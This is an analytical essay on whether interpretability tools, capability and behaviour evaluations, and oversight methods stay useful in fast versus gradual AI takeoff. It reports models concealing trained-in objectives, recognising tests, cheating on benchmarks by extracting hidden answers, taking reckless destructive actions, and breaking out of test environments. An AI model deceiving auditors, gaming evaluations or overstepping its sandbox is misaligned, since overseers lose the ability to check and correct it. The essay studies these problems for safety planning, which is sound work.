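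Probes for simple concepts can often be transferred from one model to another. A probe is a direction in a model's activation space along which the model scores high when a concept is present. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment on three open models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then used the map to transfer the probes. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes. For example, if the new model's own probe scored 0.80, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50, the transferred probe would score between 0.74 and 0.77.

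Steering, which means pushing the activations along a direction to change what the model does, transferred less well in 11 of 12 comparisons, although 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also found that steering transferred unevenly from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. Directions meant to make the model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others. So tools that read a model seem more likely to stay useful in a fast takeoff than tools that change it.

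These results are encouraging, but they come from fairly similar models, none of which was trying to hide anything. Models at the end of a fast takeoff could have far less familiar designs, and a probe that detects false trivia answers may not detect a concealed plan.

A newer kind of tool describes a model's activations in writing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries. Some early runs without this step degenerated into garbled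 text.

Such a reader can still work after modest changes to the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on twelve fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of four base models with three secret words. Each was trained to hint at its secret word without saying it. Researchers reused, unchanged, the readers they had built for the base models. The readers' descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of positions, so an auditor who read the descriptions at a few dozen positions would probably have noticed it. Building a new reader for each fine-tuned model would have taken more resources than the audit.

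A new generation of models differs from the last far more than a fine-tuned copy differs from its original. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own internals generally does better than a different model trained to explain them, even a much more capable one. Researchers may therefore have to build a new explainer from each new model. In a takeoff, the explainer would then be a copy of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the copy might report honestly even if the original would not, because the copy is rewarded for describing the activation fully. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for a model that is both able and inclined to deceive its developers.

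A recipe that researchers can apply afresh to each model may have the best chance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one that they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, they read an activation *h* with

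*word scores = U × J × h*

where *U* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation, on average, disposes the model to say now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The words it produced included "reward" and "bias" for a model that exploited flaws in its own reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model inclined to write malicious code. The researchers already knew the models' faults, so these were not blind tests. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

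Each model needs its own *J*, but computing it takes only a thousand prompts and no second network. People outside Anthropic can use the procedure too, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The procedure assumes that a model reasons with things it could put into words. Nobody knows whether that would hold for an architecture that AI systems designed for speed.

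### Could researchers rerun them in days?

In the earlier example of a fast takeoff, a company built forty versions in four months, which left three days for each. The main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took 1.5 days on 16 high-end chips. That would just about fit in three days, but the leading companies' models are probably much larger, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the whole process may be prohibitively slow and expensive at that scale. A company could speed it up by using more chips, if it was willing to divert them from building new versions.

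Reading activations this way also takes a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider doing this for much longer transcripts impractical. During a takeoff, developers could therefore use this tool to check samples of what AI researchers were doing, but not everything they did. Probes use so little compute that developers might be able to run them on all of it.

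Some evidence from practice suggests that interpretability methods carry over from one release to the next. In 2026, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also reported interpretability findings in the system card for Mythos 5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. But one company did all of this on its own models, with months between them. This is good evidence that the methods transfer across ordinary upgrades, but weak evidence that they would transfer across a capability jump.

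### Do they find what a model hides?

The best test of interpretability's usefulness is a blind audit, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 experiment, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. According to Amodei, some teams used interpretability productively. But the successful teams relied heavily on access to the model's training data, and an auditor in a takeoff might have neither that access nor the time to search the data.

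Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about one made-up research paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The researchers built their autoencoder from the target model but trained it only on generic text. Agents using it could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. Agents using sparse autoencoders did no better than agents without them.

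That is an advance, but it depends on choosing the right layer. The autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the model's knowledge of the biases. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through did not reveal that knowledge, although they often detected individual biases. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on the same kind of model had found the relevant concept there. With an unfamiliar model, auditors would have to guess the layer or train several autoencoders, which is a problem if they have little time.

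A larger experiment was less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version secretly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

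With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. A second AI wrote many varied openings, the target continued them as plain text, and the agent received the results. How much the tools that used internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They instilled each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

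| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 percentage points |

All 56 targets came from the same base model, so architecture and general ability hardly varied. Changing the training was enough to make a helpful tool harmful. Successive generations of AI differ much more, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their targets most resemble future models. A good record on today's models is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on the models at the end of a takeoff.

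More capable agents might do better than the one in this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often missed the significance of what the tools showed. One target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out concepts about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A commenter on the Alignment Forum also pointed out that commercial models go through a lot of training to seem friendly. Their conversation may therefore be less revealing than that of research models, which would make their internals more useful by comparison.

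### Would anyone act on the results?

People act readily when the fix takes little work. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

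Interpretability findings are harder to act on when they concern the model's general character. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The company can conclude that the problem isn't simple ignorance, but the finding doesn't show how to get rid of it.

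Interpretability would face its hardest test if a reading had to justify stopping a training run in the middle of a race. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability is useful for policy when it makes oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment and remains understandable to non-experts. But descriptions from natural language autoencoders often include false claims about the text a model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes and claims that recur at several positions. They could test that advice only on claims about the text, which anyone can check, and not on claims about the model's thinking. If staff wanted to halt the run because a description mentioned deception, an executive would have both reasonable grounds and a financial motive to doubt it.

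Stronger evidence would help, and so would deciding before takeoff which readings should trigger which responses. A company that waits to decide until it sees a reading could easily spend half of a ten-week takeoff arguing about what the reading means.

### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He gave up that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doesn't expect current research approaches, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Models mix many concepts together in the same neurons, even the best tools make errors, and showing that a model contains no deception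 might require understanding almost all of it. One commenter on the post said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because it may catch what other checks miss. Suppose output checks miss 20% of deceptive models and interpretability checks miss half. If the errors are independent, only 10% of deceptive models get past both. If the interpretability checks miss every model that the output checks miss, they add nothing. Interpretability can therefore be worth having even if it performs worse than prompting in a comparison such as AuditBench.

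Nanda also argues that methods which fail on superintelligence can still be valuable for the dangerous but less capable systems that come first. How long they stay valuable depends on takeoff speed, since those systems may be around for years in a gradual takeoff but only weeks in a fast one. However, AI systems could do most of the safety research in those weeks. Nanda is unsure what huge numbers of AI researchers could achieve in interpretability and allows for unexpected breakthroughs, but he guesses that using them for oversight and control should come first.

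Nanda's later statements go further. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could test on today's models. He has also said that he doesn't want the field to shrink drastically.

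Amodei does not appear to have withdrawn his forecast. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. AuditBench, which Anthropic researchers helped write, suggests that this goal is still some way off. Even on the targets where internal tools helped most, agents using those tools succeeded 46.9% of the time on average. So far the evidence fits Nanda's view better, though natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens are newer than AuditBench.

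### If industry builds the tools anyway

A gradual takeoff gives researchers time to refine their tools and try them on each generation of models, but it also gives others time to enter the field. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to make money from interpretability, especially in industries such as mortgage lending, where customers need reasons for decisions and the law can require them. The company was also investing in interpretability startups. According to Wiblin, the field had already grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If it grows to thousands during a long takeoff, one extra researcher-year now adds little to the total.

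Customers won't pay for everything that safety requires. A bank wants to know why a model turned down a mortgage application, but has little reason to fund research on whether the model is deceiving its developer. Tools built for the first purpose may help with the second, but AuditBench shows that they can do badly against a model trained not to disclose its behavior. Early researchers can therefore contribute most by building hard test cases and methods for detecting concealment. Both are also likely to stay useful longer than a detailed map of a current model, which a decade of architectural changes could make worthless.

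### How useful at each speed?

Interpretability has some value at both speeds, but there is no good evidence that it does better than the alternatives at either.

If takeoff is fast, interpretability research will probably be moderately useful, mostly through tools that need few resources and that researchers have tried on several generations of models before takeoff starts. Attempts to understand a model completely are unlikely to help unless AI systems can finish the work in weeks. A stricter audit could change this assessment. Auditors would commit to their methods in advance, then get three days with a much more capable model, built on a different architecture and trained to conceal an objective. The case for interpretability under fast takeoff would be much stronger if tools that examine the model's internals helped auditors find objectives that prompting alone missed, and very weak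 if those tools repeatedly failed on new architectures.

If takeoff is gradual, interpretability will probably do more good in total, but an hour of most interpretability work today is worth less because so many other people will work on it. Work on detecting concealment is the most likely exception. Evidence about where companies put their effort would change this assessment. If their tools began to beat prompting on the hardest AuditBench targets without any push from safety researchers, early researchers should move to something else. If several more years brought good explanations of mortgage decisions but little progress on hidden objectives, early work on concealment would be worth considerably more than it seems now.

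## Do evaluations stay useful at both speeds?

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Most need only the model's output, so a new architecture disrupts them less than it disrupts interpretability tools, and a developer can usually run last year's test on this year's model. But the result may no longer be informative, or may come too late to act on.

Whether an evaluation stays useful at both speeds depends on what it is for. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Others test behaviour by giving a model a chance to cheat, lie or get around its restrictions. A few are meant to detect whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is the closest thing anyone has to a test of takeoff speed.

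### Will the result come in time?

Suppose a test can detect a warning level of ability, and the model becomes dangerous at some higher level. Call the time between the two the crossing time. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. Even a perfect test is certain to give enough warning only if

*interval between tests + time to interpret and respond < crossing time*

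If tests are nine weeks apart and people need four weeks to interpret each result and respond, the full cycle takes three months. If the crossing takes eighteen months, people will have responded with about fifteen months to spare. They get at least eight tests early enough to act on, so the tests don't have to be very good. If each one has a 50% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others, the chance that all eight miss it is about 0.4%.

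If the crossing takes six weeks, a test has to fall within the first two to leave four weeks to respond. With one test every nine weeks, the chance of that is 22%. If the test also misses the danger half the time, the chance of a useful warning falls to 11%.

Testing every week would help, since one week between tests plus a four-week response is less than six weeks. But if the response alone takes six weeks, even constant testing is not enough, so preparing the response is at least as important as testing more often.

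Current evaluations are slow by this standard. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of its standard evaluations involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day but in practice take at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Deeper investigations take longer, and METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, so it was finishing models faster than METR could complete such a study.

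The results can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, and a ten-week takeoff could have started and finished in that time. Safety precautions add further delay, and they are needed because AI agents broke out of several tests in 2026 and attacked outside systems.

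Evaluators can gain time by clearing future models in advance. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain risks, including those from automated AI research. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an incremental improvement. Advance clearance works while progress stays on trend, but would become unreliable if progress accelerated or capabilities jumped.

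A developer can also hold back each new version until its tests are finished. In the earlier example of forty versions in four months, ten days of testing per version would add 400 days if all development stopped during the tests. Takeoff would then last about seventeen months, too long to count as fast. Such testing would protect people partly by slowing takeoff, which is also why a company in a race would be reluctant to do it.

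### How tests wear out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks and records or estimates how long each takes a human expert. On May 8, 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks were no longer hard enough.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's result depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

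| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but it used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. That was reasonable in June 2026. In a fast takeoff, however, evaluators would be trying to find out whether the trend still held, so they could not use it in place of robust measurements.

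Other tests have also become too easy. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models saturate evaluations in months, even those meant to be challenging for years.

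This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, because a test that every model passes can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. A cautious developer can treat such a model as dangerous, but doing so for every new model becomes burdensome.

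METR released a harder set of tasks on November 20, a little over six months after the May warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time of the original trend as four months. If that pace held, the time horizon tripled while models were beyond the range of METR's main public measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as well as improving rapidly.

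Tests would become outdated much sooner in a fast takeoff. Suppose a new set of tasks can measure time horizons up to eight times today's. At the current pace of one doubling every four months, the tasks would last a year. If progress were ten times faster, they would last about five weeks. Doubling the length of the hardest tasks would give evaluators another four months at the current pace, but only twelve days at the faster one. Models pass through the same range of ability at either speed, so evaluators would need about as many replacement tests in a fast takeoff but have far less time to make them.

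AI systems might make the replacements, but they can't yet do it well. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Comparing models with people is also slow, because timing a person on a three-month task takes three months, longer than a ten-week takeoff. Evaluators can estimate the time instead, but estimates are less reliable.

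### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour can also give misleading results if a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly to hide what it can do.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave early figures in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* from a September 2025 study with OpenAI. Researchers in the study could read the models' reasoning. During one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the training meant to make models safer at least doubled the rate.

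More recent evidence supports this. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The later version's outputs mentioned being in a test about twice as often. Three weeks is short enough that, in a fast takeoff, a developer might do several rounds of such training between careful behaviour tests.

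Counting these mentions probably understates the problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 talked about tests less than its predecessor did, but that further analysis suggested the model could often recognise them without saying so (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use, rather than relying on what models volunteer. Given a randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the models rated the one from a test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among the closed models tested, the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

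These figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since the researchers asked directly. They are also accurate only if the models answered honestly. Li and colleagues show that the details of such a study can affect the results more than the differences between models do. For example, the judges tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The steady rise within each family is therefore suggestive, but the exact scores are not very reliable.

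There is evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Researchers with access to a model's internals can check for this by suppressing the activations associated with being in a test. Several studies cited in *EvalDetectBench* found that such interventions change safety-relevant behaviour.

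Researchers can also compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use. In a gradual takeoff, they may have months of records for each generation. If a company releases a new version every three days, they will have very few records for each one, and a clean test result will be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

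### Learning how fast takeoff is

Evaluations may be most valuable for revealing which kind of takeoff is under way. In the earlier table of invented payoffs, the general project C was the best choice at even odds, with an expected value of 5.5. Researchers who knew the speed before they started would choose A if takeoff was fast and B if it was gradual, for an average of 8.5. Knowing the speed would therefore add 3 points, more than half of C's expected value.

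This information is less useful if it comes late. If researchers start on C and find out halfway through, they gain at most 1.5 points. They are also most likely to find out late when takeoff is fast. If they could switch to B early in a gradual takeoff but found out too late in a fast one, they would get close to 9 in the gradual takeoff and 5 in the fast one. The average would be about 7, and the whole improvement would come from the gradual takeoff.

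Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed two warning signs in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. The first was that AI had doubled the pace of software progress, meaning all AI progress that doesn't come from using more computing power. A company would then make three years of progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in under eighteen months. The second was that AI could complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks on its own. He argued that a company that saw either sign should pause unless it already had certain protections, such as outside oversight and strong information security.

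Davidson included the research tasks because he thought the measure of progress would give adequate warning only if acceleration was gradual. Suppose progress suddenly becomes ten times faster. After two months, the company has made twenty months' worth of progress. Counting the sixteen months before that, it has made three years' worth in eighteen months, and only then does the alarm go off. A ten-week takeoff would have about a week and a half left. Measuring over three months instead of eighteen would set off the same alarm after about ten days, but ordinary variation between models would cause more false alarms.

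Anthropic now tracks most of what Davidson recommended in some form. It follows its models' scores on a combined capability index, tests the models on AI research, surveys staff about productivity, and has a formal threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 did not cross that threshold. On September 1, it said Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends".

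Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic's index scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's September statement could still be accurate, because the trend may already have been accelerating. But people who judge each new model only against a rising trend can miss how fast the trend is rising.

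Davidson's first warning sign may therefore have appeared already. The 1.9-fold speedup covers all AI progress, and METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. Davidson guessed in 2023 that software accounted for about half of AI progress. If that was still true just before the acceleration, software progress would have to be about 2.8 times as fast as before to produce the overall speedup. This comparison is rough because METR's starting point is later than Davidson's.

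The measurement is also sensitive to METR's methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Staff surveys can't replace the measurement, because employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while measured progress had only doubled.

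In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI reliably handles only much shorter tasks than the charts imply. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts suggested. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding. Both his evidence and the failure of AI systems to design useful evaluations suggest that Davidson's second sign has not appeared.

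Even an accurate measurement of acceleration doesn't show how long takeoff will last, because the acceleration may stop. METR saw no significant obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

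Unreleased models make it even harder for outsiders to see an acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A funder who waits for public benchmarks to show which takeoff is under way would probably find out after everyone else.

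### Which tests to build before takeoff

Another test of abilities that current models almost have is probably not worth building. In a gradual takeoff, companies and outside evaluators will build plenty of such tests anyway, and in a fast one, models will pass them within weeks.

Tasks far beyond today's models are more useful, especially if people have already recorded how long humans take on them. Faster ways to check for cheating are also more useful, since human review adds to the one or two weeks an evaluation now takes. This work is most useful in a fast takeoff, when there won't be time to do it from scratch. The tests still have to be hard enough, and people have to be ready to act on the results.

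Work on behaviour tests is probably more useful in a gradual takeoff, because researchers can keep comparing test results with how models behave in real use. Early researchers can probably add most by finding out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, since customers are unlikely to ask for this research.

Better measurement of the pace of AI research would help whether takeoff is fast or gradual, if the results reach people who can act on them. Placing outside evaluators permanently inside companies could save the weeks they now spend arranging access and learning how the company works. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who calls METR's study a good illustration of why such evaluators are a good idea. He also defends the redactions, arguing that details about what is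 driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. Embedded evaluators could at least publish regular estimates of the pace of progress without explaining its causes, which would be enough for researchers elsewhere to start changing their plans.

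## Do training, oversight and control methods survive a rapid rise in capability?

Evaluations can show that a model misbehaves, but developers need other methods to make it behave well, or to limit the damage if it doesn't. Most of those methods depend on a judge, which may be a person or another AI system. During training, the judge scores the model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. Once the model is in use, a judge may watch what it does and step in if something looks wrong. The judge is often weaker than the model, because the developer has nothing stronger that it trusts.

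A weaker judge can still be useful, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished one is right. But if the model gets too far ahead of the judge, the judge starts to reward answers that only look right. So when the judge is the previous model, the size of each step in capability matters more than how quickly the steps come.

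Suppose a model can reliably supervise a successor up to 10% more capable than itself, on an invented scale. In the earlier example, a company built forty versions in four months. If each is 10% better than the last, the final version is 45 times as capable as the model the company started with, and each version was supervised by a model competent to do so. If the company makes the same gain in the same four months but with only four versions, each is 2.6 times as capable as the one before, which is too large a jump for its predecessor to supervise reliably.

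Speed still matters because it limits how carefully anyone can check each handover from one version to the next. Suppose each handover has a 0.1% chance of letting through a serious fault that all later versions inherit. Over forty handovers, the chance of at least one such fault is about 4%. If haste raises the chance per handover to 1%, the chance over forty handovers rises to 33%.

### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

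Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which training and design methods would fail under the same conditions. They rated each of seven methods against seven "failure modes", conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The ratings, which they call exploratory, rest on argument and earlier literature, not on new experiments. They left out evaluations and control methods.

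Four of the methods depend on a judge or a weaker teacher. In training from human feedback, the model learns from people's scores of its outputs. In training from AI feedback, another AI system does the scoring, following principles that people wrote. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels training examples for a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its supervisor. In earlier experiments, it often did, though not on every task.

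Representation engineering steers a model's activations towards or away from concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can solve. A stronger system is then trained on the combined answers, and the person repeats the process with that system. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own.

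One of the seven failure modes is extreme or discontinuous growth in capability. Developers might also refuse to accept the method's drawbacks, mostly lower performance. Models might learn early to fake good behaviour, or collude with the systems meant to check them. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in general. Judging a task might be hardly easier than doing it. Finally, good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations.

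The table shows each method's rating for growth in capability and the number of failure modes that Dung and Mai's table marks against it.

| Method | Vulnerable to extreme or discontinuous capability? | Main reason | Failure modes, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Yes | People can't judge work far beyond their own ability | 5 |
| Debate | Yes | At some level, people can no longer follow the arguments | 5, plus 1 unclear |
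| AI feedback | Yes | Nobody has shown that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Yes | After a large jump, the old model may be too weak to teach the new one | 6 |
| Representation engineering | No | It acts on the internal causes of behaviour, however capable the model is | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | No | People split up the tasks, which governs what the AI learns | 2 |
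| Scientist AI | Unclear | It might develop goals anyway, or do harm without them | 1, plus 2 unclear |

This rating combines very high ability, rapid progress and sudden jumps, which have different consequences for takeoff. Human feedback and debate fail when ability gets too high. Dung and Mai write that the speed or discontinuity of progress has no special relevance to human feedback. Debate should keep working for longer, but they compare a person judging superintelligent debaters to a gorilla judging a debate between people. Both methods would reach their limits whether takeoff is fast or gradual, but a gradual takeoff would give researchers more time to notice the limit coming and prepare a replacement.

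AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail when ability jumps. In the example above, they might work through all forty small steps but fail at the first of the four large ones, although both takeoffs are equally fast. So the four "yes" ratings are weaker evidence against these methods in a fast takeoff than they appear.

The two "no" ratings are also less reassuring than they look. Representation engineering works only if researchers can find the right directions inside each new model. In the interpretability experiments described earlier, directions for steering a model transferred unevenly even between similar models. Dung and Mai offer no test on a much more capable model.

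Iterated amplification gets its rating partly because it limits capability. A person has to split up every task, which is expensive and at some point probably becomes too complex for people. Dung and Mai consider this limit a drawback that developers may not accept, and they know of no leading system trained this way. A company in a race would probably use another method, and then nobody would benefit from iterated amplification's safety at high capability.

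The table and the text disagree in several places. The table marks Scientist AI as unclear on capability, but the text concludes that capability is a failure mode, since a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people even if it had no goals at the start. The text seems more reliable here because it gives a concrete reason. The table also marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both, which would raise its count of failure modes from two to four. The discussion describes representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception, but the table and the earlier analysis also list dangerous generalisation.

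These discrepancies affect the paper's advice. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering because, in their analysis, each covers most of the other's weaknesses. But if capability jumps, debate may fail, and safety would then depend on representation engineering, whose rating on capability is supported by little evidence.

### Betting on small steps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research plan, which explicitly relies on "approximate continuity". This is the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase, with no large jumps relative to these inputs. The plan does not assume that growth is smooth over calendar time. If millions of AI researchers produced a decade of progress in a few months, capability would rise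 very quickly but might still be on trend relative to the research effort behind it.

If AI capabilities improve without large jumps, developers can test their methods on each generation and correct mistakes before the next one. They can also prepare for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale might bring, and leave much more powerful systems for later. Without that assumption, neither approach is safe. Shah and colleagues think that if progress went in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, some major problem would very likely catch developers unprepared. They add that safety margins have to widen as progress becomes less predictable, until adequate protection becomes impractical.

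Smaller surprises are tolerable if they meet three conditions. A model should not go straight from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises must be rare enough that developers can mount an emergency response to each. They must also be narrow, because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will usually still lack other abilities it would need to carry out a dangerous plan.

The evidence for continuity is fairly good for models built in similar ways. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Another study predicted scores on broad benchmarks less precisely, with errors of up to 20 points when computing power grew tenfold. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to over 90% on a single task, and the two they describe involved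 roughly ten times as much training compute.

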